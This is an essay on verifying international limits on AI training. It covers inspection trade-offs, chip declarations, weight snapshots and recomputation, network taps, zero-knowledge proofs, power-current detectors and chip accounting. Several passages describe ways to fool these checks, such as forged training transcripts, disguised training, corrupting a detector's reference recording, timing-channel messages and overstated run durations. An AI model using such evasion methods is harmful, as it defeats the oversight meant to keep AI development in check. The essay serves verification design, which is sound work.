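Cankaya designed the system mainly for inference, where each request produces an output that leaves the building. It suits training less well, because the chips constantly exchange data and a run can go a long time between checkpoints. An audit might have to use the whole data centre to repeat the work between two checkpoints. Newer training methods divide the work among groups of chips that communicate only occasionally, so inspectors might be able to repeat one group's share, if the calculation gives exactly the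 same result each time. The design is still at an early stage, and its sealed rooms would also need guards, cameras and tamper-evident housings.

### Why inspections can prevent an agreement

States had to decide how much to show their rivals long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states often refuse unrestricted inspections because the inspectors would also learn things that could help an enemy in a war or an arms race. They use this to explain why states spend so much on arms races when an agreement could leave both sides better off. They consider the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

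In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state is tempted to arm and another monitors it. For an agreement to work, inspections must reveal enough that secret arming isn't worthwhile (the transparency requirement), but not so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the agreement (the security requirement).

The first condition can be written as an inequality. Leaving out the model's discount for future gains, it is

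[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the extra value the agreement creates, G is what the cheating state gains if it succeeds, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheating state's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain.

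If λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1, the monitor has to detect at least 63 percent of attempts. An agreement is possible if inspections become dangerous to the other state only once they can detect 80 percent, but not if they become dangerous at 50 percent, even though both sides would benefit from one. A milder limit that lowered G to 25 would reduce the required detection rate to 25 percent.

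Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several historical cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspections. The office that had concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A developer or state that refuses to open its data centre might likewise be protecting a secret unrelated to any violation.

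Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspections, which Britain opposed partly because they would have exposed how poorly equipped it was. A large AI data centre is similarly visible while under construction, but a training run inside a data centre is much harder to observe from outside.

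The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a better instrument can limit what an inspection reveals. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept them on its own territory. The negotiators eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

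These cases fit the theory well, but the trade-off is not the only obstacle to arms control. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be seriously open to a deal. Vaynman's later book, according to a summary in New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make agreements possible. Even a technically perfect inspection system would therefore need the right political conditions.

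### What a declaration of chip use reveals

The trade-off is worse when the restricted activity shares a site with other secrets. An AI data centre may hold model weights, training code, customers' data and military work on the same chips. Harack and colleagues note that the trade-off is milder if the other side's intelligence services already know what an inspection would reveal. It could disappear if a check revealed only whether a party was complying.

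By this standard, declaring who owns chips is fairly safe. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* already estimates ownership from company disclosures and outside analysts' figures, so a declaration would mainly make those estimates more precise. But it would reveal little about AI development, because most leading developers don't own the chips they use.

A declaration of chip use is more revealing. Outsiders have to estimate chip use from power capacity, financial filings and other indirect evidence, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* does. If a company reported that it had moved half its chips from serving customers to one training run, competitors could infer that a new model was coming and prepare their own. If it reported a growing share for reinforcement learning, they could guess which methods were working. A foreign government might learn how much capacity the company had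 set aside for an intelligence agency. The allocation reports proposed for pacing would make some of this public every two weeks.

Exact chip locations are sensitive even in an ownership declaration. An inspector would like to find every chip at its declared address, but a military that depends on those chips won't want to give its enemy a list of targets. Harack and colleagues suggest combining strict monitoring of the chips with measures that make them impossible to locate accurately. This could protect military sites, though it would make physical visits harder to arrange.

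The party that receives disclosed information can also abuse it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that verification could hinder innovation and concentrate information and power. It recommends covering only large-scale computing, which would keep a developer's small experiments private, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### When rivals exchange their plans

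Companies that share information directly with rivals also risk breaking competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and coordinated behaviour that restrict competition. A promise by several AI companies to delay their next models could fall under either prohibition, and an exchange of training plans could serve as evidence of such a promise.

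Good intentions are not a reliable defence under competition law. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond what the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by reporting the arrangement. An AI agreement would aim to hold back a dangerous technology rather than a beneficial one, but it would also involve rivals jointly limiting technical progress.

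Plans are more sensitive than past results. If a company tells its competitors when its next run will start and how large it will be, they can adjust their own plans without making an explicit agreement. The notice that a developer files weeks before a run should therefore go to a government or inspectorate, which can tell the other companies only whether everyone remains within the limit.

Combining several AI companies' figures gives each company limited protection, because there are so few leading developers that each could subtract its own figures and guess much about the others. American competition authorities once had a safe harbour for exchanges of price and cost data in health care, which other industries also used as a guide. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old. At least five providers had to contribute to each statistic, and none could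 account for more than a quarter of it. With so few leading developers, AI companies would have struggled to meet these conditions even before the authorities withdrew the guidance in 2023.

Governments can avoid most of this difficulty by making disclosure a legal duty, so that companies report without having to make an agreement with their rivals. If governments want companies to coordinate voluntarily, they may need to grant an exemption. The US Defense Production Act already gives a defence to companies that follow certain government-sponsored agreements, but it is uncertain whether an agreement to slow AI development would qualify.

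### Delay, redaction and sealed records

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect both sides and disclose only whether each complied. In principle this removes the trade-off, but each state has to trust that the inspectors will report the other side's violations and that the other side won't use them to spy. The UN inspectors in Iraq lost the second kind of trust.

Delaying disclosure protects information that loses value with age. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, year-old methods need almost three times as much compute as the latest ones. Delaying the publication of training code by a year would therefore keep a secret project well behind.

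A treaty partner can't wait that long if a hidden violation could erase its lead within a year, so delay suits public disclosure better than reports to the other government. Delay would also protect less if the treaty succeeded in slowing improvements in methods. If methods improved only a third as fast, halving the required compute every 24 months, a secret project using year-old code would need only about 40 percent more compute than one using current code.

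Redaction can work faster, but the reader can't tell whether a missing passage concealed a trade secret or evidence of a violation. In METR's four-company assessment, the companies could choose what to redact from the information they had shared. Filtered transparency is somewhat better because both governments must approve the reports, although either could delay publication by refusing. As with the missile sensor, the parties could instead agree beforehand on a measurement that never collects the sensitive details. For a cap on training runs, they could use a device that reports only whether the total FLOP exceeded the limit.

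A cryptographic commitment lets a developer keep its records to itself but prevents it from quietly changing them. The developer calculates a fingerprint of a record and publishes the fingerprint at once. If someone challenges the record later, the developer produces the original, and anyone with access to it can check that the fingerprint matches. A rival could guess a simple record from its fingerprint. If a developer committed only to the percentage of its chips used for research, a rival could calculate the fingerprint of every whole number from 0 to 100 and find the match. To prevent this, the developer attaches a long random number to the record before calculating the fingerprint and reveals that number only when challenged.

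A false record also has a valid fingerprint, so inspectors still have to test its contents, for instance by repeating part of the computation. Each challenge exposes some of the records. If each challenge opened a random 1 percent of them, a hundred challenges would reveal about 63 percent. Opening the records in a sealed room, as the Glass Perimeter does, would reduce the harm from this exposure. The treaty would also have to limit the number of challenges, or a rival could use repeated requests to learn what it was never supposed to see.

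## Testing whether a declared run was described truthfully

To find out whether a sealed record was false from the start, inspectors need either a trace that the chips left while they worked or the result of doing some of the work again. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, combined the two in a scheme that researchers still treat as a starting point. (Chinchilla was a large language model.)

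### Copying weights from the chips

A chip used in training must hold some of the model's weights in its memory. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so developers split the weights into pieces and put one piece on each chip. Training keeps changing every piece, so a copy of one piece at a given moment is evidence of all the training that led up to it.

Under Shavit's proposal, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) briefly stops the chip at random moments and copies its share of the weights. The developer keeps the copy. The firmware calculates a hash of the copy and either stores the hash on the chip or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The timing is random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

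Inspectors later examine a random selection of chips, at the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for physical damage. A state that holds its own chips for months can probably defeat their software protections, but most ways of doing so leave marks. The developer must then produce a training transcript for every hash, containing the run's settings, the training data in order and a series of checkpoints. If the training described in the transcript really produced the recorded weights, inspectors can use the transcript to calculate the FLOP, check the data and test the finished model.

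Inspectors can catch a large run by examining a small number of chips. Shavit assumes that each chip copies its weights about once every ten days, and that inspectors want a 90 percent chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed. If the developer owned 100,000 chips, about 4 percent of them would take part, and inspectors would need to examine only 60 chips a year.

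| Size of the forbidden run (FLOP) | Inspections a year if the developer owns 100,000 chips | Inspections a year if it owns 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit calculates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, would be enough to catch runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Shavit's estimate assumes 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. MIRI's draft treaty bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and catching runs that small would take roughly ten times as many inspectors.

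A copy made before the run passes the limit does not prove a violation, since the developer could have stopped there. The 90 percent chance therefore applies only to runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors can compensate by sampling as if the limit were half as high, which roughly doubles their work.

The firmware is a bigger obstacle. It has to identify which part of the memory holds weights and distinguish training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to tell training from other computing and would exempt some chips at first, so the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets inspectors monitor. Many chips already on the market lacked the necessary security features. The inspecting side also has to trust the company that writes the firmware, and China would be unlikely to accept Nvidia's assurance that American chips report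 accurately on American training.

### Repeating part of the run

A transcript proves little until someone tests it, but repeating the whole run would take as much compute as the original. Shavit therefore borrows from Proof-of-Learning, a method Jia and colleagues devised in 2021 to let developers prove they had trained a model. Inspectors pick two neighbouring checkpoints, continue training from the earlier one with the declared data, settings and number of steps, and compare the result with the later one. Small rounding differences between chips build up and prevent a perfect match, so inspectors accept any result within a set distance. A match shows that the declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next.

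If a fraction f of the record is false and inspectors test n randomly chosen pieces, the chance that they find at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

The part in brackets is the chance that a single piece is sound. Raising it to the power n gives the chance that all the tested pieces are sound and the inspectors notice nothing.

Suppose the developer of the 90-day run in the earlier example saved a checkpoint every hour, dividing the run into 2,160 segments. In 108 of them, or 5 percent, it trained on forbidden data and declared something else. Testing 20 segments chosen at random gives a 64 percent chance of finding at least one false declaration. Testing 59 raises the chance to 95 percent and requires 59 hours of recomputation, or 2.7 percent of the original run.

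The number of tests needed depends on the fraction of segments that are false, f, and hardly at all on the length of the run. Inspectors need about 3 ÷ f tests for a 95 percent chance of catching at least one false segment. If only 0.5 percent of the segments were false, they would need about 600 tests, covering more than a quarter of the run. The formula assumes that a false segment always fails its test. If 5 percent of the segments were false but half of those passed, 59 tests would catch at least one only 78 percent of the time.

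Random testing is weak against some omissions. A developer that leaves out a long stretch from the middle of its record needs only one false segment to bridge the gap, and a random sample of 59 segments would probably miss it. But the weights would probably change far more across that segment than across its neighbours. Inspectors should also measure the change between every pair of consecutive checkpoints, which takes almost no computation.

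Nobody yet has a test that a determined developer can't fool. Researchers soon found ways to construct false transcripts that passed the original Proof-of-Learning test, which has to stop an outsider from claiming someone else's model. A treaty inspector would face a harder problem, because the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to spend more than the original run cost on a convincing fake. Shavit leaves a provably secure test as an open problem. Inspectors do have one advantage, because the developer must commit to its transcript before it knows how they will test it. They can keep some of their tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does.

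Shavit proposes running the tests on a cluster that both sides trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The developer brings its data and weights there, and the inspectors learn only whether the tests succeeded. Such a cluster may be hard to build and maintain, since each side will suspect the other of tampering with it.

### Which data the model learned from

The same transcript can show which data a developer used if the developer commits to the data and their order before training starts. The developer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce or when a chip will copy them, so it can't design a false dataset to fit them. Shavit would also require every declared run to start from random weights that a known generator produces from a short published number. Otherwise a developer could present the last part of a long run as a complete short run.

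Inspectors may want to confirm that a batch belonged to the committed dataset without seeing the rest. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, proposes using a Merkle tree for this. The developer hashes every batch, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains, which it publishes. To show that a batch was in the dataset, it reveals the batch and the other hashes needed to recompute the published one, about 20 for a dataset of a million batches.

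Proving that something was absent from the data is harder. If one document in 100,000 came from a forbidden source, a random sample of 10,000 documents would include at least one of them less than 10 percent of the time. A program could search the whole dataset inside the trusted cluster using a small fraction of the compute needed for training, but it would find only what its programmers had thought to look for.

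Reinforcement learning is also difficult to check because the developer can't commit beforehand to training data that the model produces during the run. Shavit sees no obvious solution. A developer could perhaps commit to the tasks and the grader in advance, then log a hash of each batch of the model's attempts before training on it. Inspectors would then have to repeat some of the attempts as well as the updates.

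### Recording what passes through the cables

Waiting for new firmware on every chip could take years, so more recent proposals rely on recording the traffic in a data centre's cables instead. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that governments could add quickly to existing data centres. Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, record what the chips receive and send. The developer declares which computations produced that traffic. Both sides then repeat some of the computations, each on hardware it trusts, and compare the results under controlled conditions. If both get the recorded output, the declared program and input do produce it.

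This removes the need for a cluster that both sides trust. A developer can't rig the inspectors' computer, and the inspectors can't invent a mismatch unnoticed, because the developer's own computer repeats the same work. But the inspectors' computer has to handle the developer's secrets, so the related Glass Perimeter design puts it in a sealed room. The system is still a design, which Cankaya offers as a working paper for other researchers to criticise.

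*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes taps on all the wires that connect a cluster with the outside world. The taps calculate hashes of everything that enters or leaves. An auditor can later demand the original data behind any hash, which the developer sends to a secure facility for checking. This is meant to stop a developer from smuggling out the results of undeclared work, since a secretly trained model is of little use if neither its weights nor its answers can leave the cluster without a record.

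Hashes don't detect messages hidden in the exact timing of the data or in spare fields of the headers that specify where a network should deliver it. The design therefore includes a gateway that removes these signals before the traffic leaves. When the system needs a random number, the two sides generate it jointly so that neither can control the result. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, plus a comparatively small sum for parts. This low estimate is for a device that doesn't have to withstand years of attack by a state.

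Inspectors can learn little about how a run proceeded by tapping a cluster's external network connections, because the cluster can train for days while sending out almost no data. To check the training itself, they would have to tap the cables between the cluster's machines, over which chips exchange proposed adjustments to the model's weights. Even those taps would miss data that passes between chips in the same machine.

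Checking a recomputed result by its hash also requires an exact match, because the smallest rounding difference produces a completely different hash. Shavit's inspectors, by contrast, can accept a result that is nearly right. The developer therefore has to make its chips perform every calculation in exactly the same way each time. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows training by 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The slowdown could be much greater for large models. With one common way of dividing a model among chips, the standard settings for exact repetition reduce the bandwidth between chips by 64 to 89 percent, and avoiding that loss would require new software.

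### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could let inspectors check a developer's claim without seeing any secrets. It establishes that a statement about hidden data is true and reveals nothing else about the data. For inference, a developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment to a model's weights. The developer can then prove that those weights produced a particular answer from a given prompt. Inspectors can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

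Producing the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described zero-knowledge checks as thousands of times slower than plain inference. In November, Anthropic and academic partners released FlashProve, an open-source prototype that needs 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). FlashProve works with mixture-of-experts models, which many leading developers now use.

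Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) starts from the commercial problem that customers can't tell whether a middleman has secretly substituted a cheaper model. It adds that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with pacing rules. Constantin's *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026) sums up the work as "intermediate progress".

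With an overhead of 95 times, proving every answer would be impractical, since a service that ran on 1,000 chips would need about 95,000 more. But the sampling formula also applies here, so the company could commit to all its answers and then prove one in 10,000, chosen at random afterwards. This would increase the computation it needs by about 1 percent. If the company gave 100 million answers a day, inspectors would receive 10,000 proofs a day, enough to catch even rare substitutions.

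FlashProve can't show how a developer trained a model. It could help enforce a waiting period by showing that AI agents doing research ran on an older model rather than the restricted one. Inspectors could also use it to confirm that the model in service has the same weights as the final checkpoint in a declaration. But both uses cover only the answers the company has recorded, so inspectors would need taps or other evidence that the record is complete.

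Proving a training run is much harder because a run consists of a very long series of steps, each of which involves more computation than an answer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* put the overhead at about 500,000 times. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues attribute that figure to the way earlier systems work. Those systems convert the model to a simplified kind of arithmetic and then prove everything. The new design would check the arithmetic that the chips actually performed, and only for randomly chosen parts of the run:

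1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's architecture, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. During training, the chips calculate hashes of selected intermediate results at every step, and taps calculate hashes of the traffic between machines.
3. Once these hashes are final, a random draw selects a step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips.
4. The developer produces a zero-knowledge proof that the repeated values match the published hashes and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

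The taps are essential because all the other hashes come from the developer. Without the independent record the taps provide, the developer could publish a consistent set of hashes for a run that never took place while using its chips for something else.

The design could also prove during the run that a condition still holds, for example that the FLOP used so far are below a cap. Inspectors would then learn of a violation before the model was finished.

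Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that all this would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2–10 million for a $100 million run, not including the cost of producing the proofs. The developer would also have to store the weights from the last 100 steps, which would take about 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion parameters. To answer questions about any earlier step, it would have to store far more or be able to replay the run exactly from older checkpoints.

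Nobody has built the system yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. They also list 13 open problems. The design covers only the pre-training of dense models in a single data centre. It leaves out mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning and runs spread over several sites, all of which are used to train many leading models. The team chose dense pre-training because it is the simplest case and because every later version of a model depends on its first run. That order makes sense for research, but a treaty signed in three years would probably still need another method for much of the training it covered.

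### Measuring the electric current

Training and inference load a chip differently, which changes the current it draws. Inspectors can measure current from outside, without reading any data or relying on the chip's software. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested whether such measurements can reveal training that an operator has hidden among declared work.

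Kimpson clamped a current probe around a supply cable of one Nvidia H200 and took about 200,000 readings a second, for 23.4 hours in all. The chip ran a small language model. The declared work was inference and idling, while the undeclared work included ordinary training and training disguised in five ways, such as by alternating it with inference.

Earlier detectors learned from examples of training. Kimpson notes that their success rates fell sharply, in one study to 43 percent, against some disguises that weren't in those examples. Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looks like. It cut the recording into five-second windows, scored each for how unusual it was, and flagged those above a threshold. It raised an alarm if three of five consecutive windows were flagged.

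The detector flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows that contained training, disguised or not. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of training that alternated with inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

One false alarm per 8.8 hours on each chip comes to about 11,000 an hour across 100,000 chips, or 270,000 a day. To bring this down to one a day, each chip would have to average about 270 years between false alarms. The measured rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single event. If false alarms occur independently, the true rate could be anywhere from about 300 to 60,000 an hour across the 100,000 chips. The chip was also idle for all but half an hour of the 8.8 hours. There was no false alarm during that half hour of inference, but it was so short that the true rate on a busy chip could be as high as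 six an hour.

A large training run uses many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for clusters. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 30 of the 100,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, and a hidden run on 1,000 chips would stand out. This works only if false alarms on different chips are independent. A software update could set off thousands together, and Kimpson tested only one chip and so couldn't measure how often alarms would coincide.

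Errors in the reference recording of declared work are more dangerous, because they can disable the detector without anyone noticing. The first part of the recording trains the detector to recognize declared work, and the second sets the threshold. When Kimpson left idling out of both parts, the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the chip's idle time. Kimpson calls this a loud failure, since any inspector would see that something was wrong. When idling was missing from only the first part, the threshold rose so far that the detector missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to work perfectly.

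An operator could cause a silent failure deliberately by running some training while the inspectors record the reference. In Kimpson's test, the detector missed the best-disguised training completely once training made up about 5 percent of the part of the reference that sets the threshold. Inspectors could check the detector by running training themselves and seeing whether it raises an alarm, but their training would have to resemble the disguised training they fear, because the corrupted detector still flagged undisguised training more than 99 percent of the time. They would therefore have to guess what the disguised training would look like.

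Kimpson concludes that inspectors must witness the reference recording and spread it over several days. A detector trained on a few minutes of one day's inference flagged 29 percent of the inference on other days. The recording would also have to cover every kind of work the operator declares, which would be a long list for a company that serves many models to millions of customers.

An alarm means only that the chip did something unlike its declaration. Harmless computing unrelated to AI kept the detector in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. Even a correct alarm doesn't show what the operator trained or how much, so current measurements are most useful for deciding where to apply slower methods such as recomputation. The treaty's enforcement rules should specify how inspectors respond to an alarm.

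The experiment was also far smaller in scale than a real data centre. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, and a model with 1 trillion would be about 6,000 times larger. The experiment didn't test disguises that adapt to the detector, which a determined state would use.

### Inference first, or training

None of these methods is ready for a treaty. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, infers that a pause on training agreed today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres reopen, so it is important to decide which to build first.

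The AI Futures Project's AI 2040 plan would start with inference-only verification, which establishes that monitored chips do nothing except run permitted models. Checks on training would follow. Inference is easier to check because an answer depends only on fixed weights and a fairly short input, so inspectors can repeat the computation in isolation. They can repeat a training step only if they have the exact state that the previous steps produced.

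Inspectors might be able to prevent training without recognising it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests erasing the chips' memory every few minutes, before a developer can finish copying new checkpoints elsewhere. At 1 gigabyte per second, copying a model with 1 trillion parameters would take 17 minutes, so erasing the memory every five minutes would be frequent enough. A second measure, recomputing outputs, could cut the capacity for hidden messages to less than 0.01 percent of the traffic. The post's guess is that either measure would make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developers would need at least a year to get around it unless AI greatly accelerated their research. That may be optimistic, since AI already does a growing share of that research.

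Lui (2026) warns in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* against putting most of the money and political effort into this work, but doesn't object to the work itself. Inference-only checks could support a coordinated global pause on training. Checking training itself is probably harder, but it would let some training continue under agreed limits.

Lui's warning seems right, because many of the limits under discussion, such as a cap on the size of runs, would allow some training. If negotiators had only inference-only tools, they could not check such a cap and would have to choose between banning all training and trusting that the cap was kept. The AI 2040 plan partly avoids this problem, because auditors on its research campuses would watch the training while automatic checks covered the inference data centres.

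Inference-only verification also depends on how the model's answers are used. Because reinforcement learning relies heavily on inference, a data centre that passed every check could still do much of the computation needed to train a new model. The developer would need other chips to update the weights, and those chips might be at a site the inspectors don't know about.

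## Finding training that nobody declared

Confirming the declared training runs cannot prove that a state declared all of them, although finding a single undeclared run proves that it did not. To judge completeness, inspectors need an independent estimate of how much training the state could have done, and a way to search for any it did not declare. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq lacked both before the 1991 Gulf War, and they missed a secret weapons program.

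### What inspectors missed in Iraq

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. Under the standard agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and the facilities that hold it. The material present at the last inspection, plus what has arrived since, minus what has left, should equal the material there now. To check this, inspectors compare the operators' books with their own measurements, and use seals and cameras to cover the time between visits.

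The agreement was supposed to cover all of a state's nuclear material, and the IAEA could ask for a special inspection outside declared facilities. In practice, inspectors checked declared material at declared facilities.

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where they found the declared reactor fuel in place. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The programme's main method used huge electromagnets, a technique from the American bomb project of the 1940s that most experts considered obsolete. Western intelligence agencies missed most of the programme too.

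After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access. A defector described the magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the following month.

In response, the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as enrichment research, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. In its yearly findings, the IAEA can conclude that all of a state's nuclear material stayed in peaceful use if the state has adopted the protocol and the agency has found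 no sign of undeclared material or activities. For a state without the protocol, it concludes only that declared material stayed in peaceful use.

The protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 states have brought it into force, some of the most worrying states have not. Iran applied it for a few years, stopped, resumed under the 2015 nuclear deal and stopped again in 2021.

An AI treaty could copy the wider declarations and short-notice visits from nuclear safeguards, but it would have no equivalent of the particle samples. Enriching uranium leaves traces that are very hard to remove, while a developer can erase a chip's memory in seconds. The chips themselves are the most durable evidence, so most proposals start by counting them.

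### A declaration that inspections backed up

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that came into force in 2011, is a good example of a data exchange that worked. Each side could deploy at most 1,550 strategic nuclear warheads, on at most 700 missiles and bombers. Twice a year they exchanged lists of these weapons with their locations and serial numbers, and they reported changes in between. Each side could also inspect the other up to 18 times a year at short notice. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile and counted its warheads. The people filling in the list didn't know which missile the inspectors would choose, so any false entry could be discovered.

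These inspections tested whether declarations were correct. To check that they were complete, the two countries relied mostly on their own satellites, which each had promised the other not to obstruct, and on the difficulty of hiding silos, submarines and bomber bases. The treaty set no limit on warheads in storage, which satellites can't count. Chips in an ordinary-looking building are more like stored warheads than silos.

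Inspections under the New START treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* cites the expiry in arguing that an AI deal shouldn't be expected to last forever.

Baker (2023) reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* and was fairly optimistic about applying their lessons to AI. Baker argues that certain preparations would reduce the foreseeable difficulties to levels that nuclear verification has managed successfully. The argument applies mainly to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it weakens as the number of chips falls.

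### Hidden work at known sites

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and four co-authors, distinguishes two ways a state's declarations can be incomplete. The state may do undeclared work at a known data centre, or it may have data centres or large scattered collections of chips that nobody else knows about. Iraq did the equivalent of both in its nuclear programme, doing undeclared work at known sites and keeping other sites secret.

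At a known data centre, inspectors can count the chips, so they know how many chip-hours the developer has to explain. The easiest way to cheat may be to exaggerate how long a declared job took. Suppose the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example finishes a run in 45 days at 40 percent utilisation, but the developer declares 90 days at 20 percent. The declared FLOP are correct and a recomputed sample matches, but the developer has 45 days left to train something else, enough for another 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

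If a developer claims that a 45-day run took 90 days and uses the remaining time for undeclared training, a power meter alone might not expose the lie, because the cluster was busy for all 90 days. Inspectors would have to know how fast the declared job could have run on those chips and how much power it should have used. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists such estimates among the open research problems. Network taps and dated copies of the weights would make the lie harder to maintain, since the developer would have to spread the evidence of a 45-day run over 90 days.

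These instruments only help at data centres where someone has installed them. To check other data centres, inspectors have to begin with the supply of chips.

### The chip balance sheet

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reported in 2025 that about 90 percent of the most advanced ones came from a single manufacturer, TSMC in Taiwan. Inspectors could therefore draw up a balance sheet like the one for nuclear material:

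chips made − chips lost or retired − chips declared = chips unexplained.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May. A balance sheet for that total might look like this, though the figures in every line but the first are invented.

| Line | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Made | 20.0 |
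| Lost or retired | 0.7 |
| Declared | 19.1 |
| **Unexplained** | **0.2** |

The last line is a small difference between large numbers, so small percentage errors in them can exceed it. If the production figure were off by up to 10 percent in either direction, the remainder could be anything from 2.2 million missing chips to an impossible surplus of 1.8 million. To detect 0.2 million missing chips, inspectors have to know each line to well within 1 percent of the total.

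Public data are nowhere near that accurate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates production from financial reports, company statements and press coverage, and most of its 90 percent confidence intervals run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The estimates are best for Nvidia and worst for Amazon's own chips. They include chips that customers have received but not installed, make no deduction for retired chips, and leave out smaller manufacturers. They are good enough for following the industry, but a treaty would need the manufacturers' own records, with a serial number for every chip.

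Serial numbers would also avoid disputes over how many H100s each chip is equivalent to. If inspectors count physical chips before converting them to H100 equivalents, they can't mistake a disagreement over the conversion ratio for missing hardware.

The figure for lost and retired chips is the easiest to falsify. If the states in the example reported 0.9 million chips as scrapped instead of 0.7 million, no chips would be left unaccounted for. A treaty could require owners to hand over dead chips for inspection or destroy them in front of witnesses, and count any other chip reported lost or retired as still in use.

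Accounting for a country's AI compute also requires trade records. Epoch AI's *AI chips* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips China made itself. Such records miss chips that someone has deliberately kept out of them.

That has already happened on a large scale. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, despite American export controls. If each was about as powerful as an H100, they would amount to more than twice the shortfall in the example.

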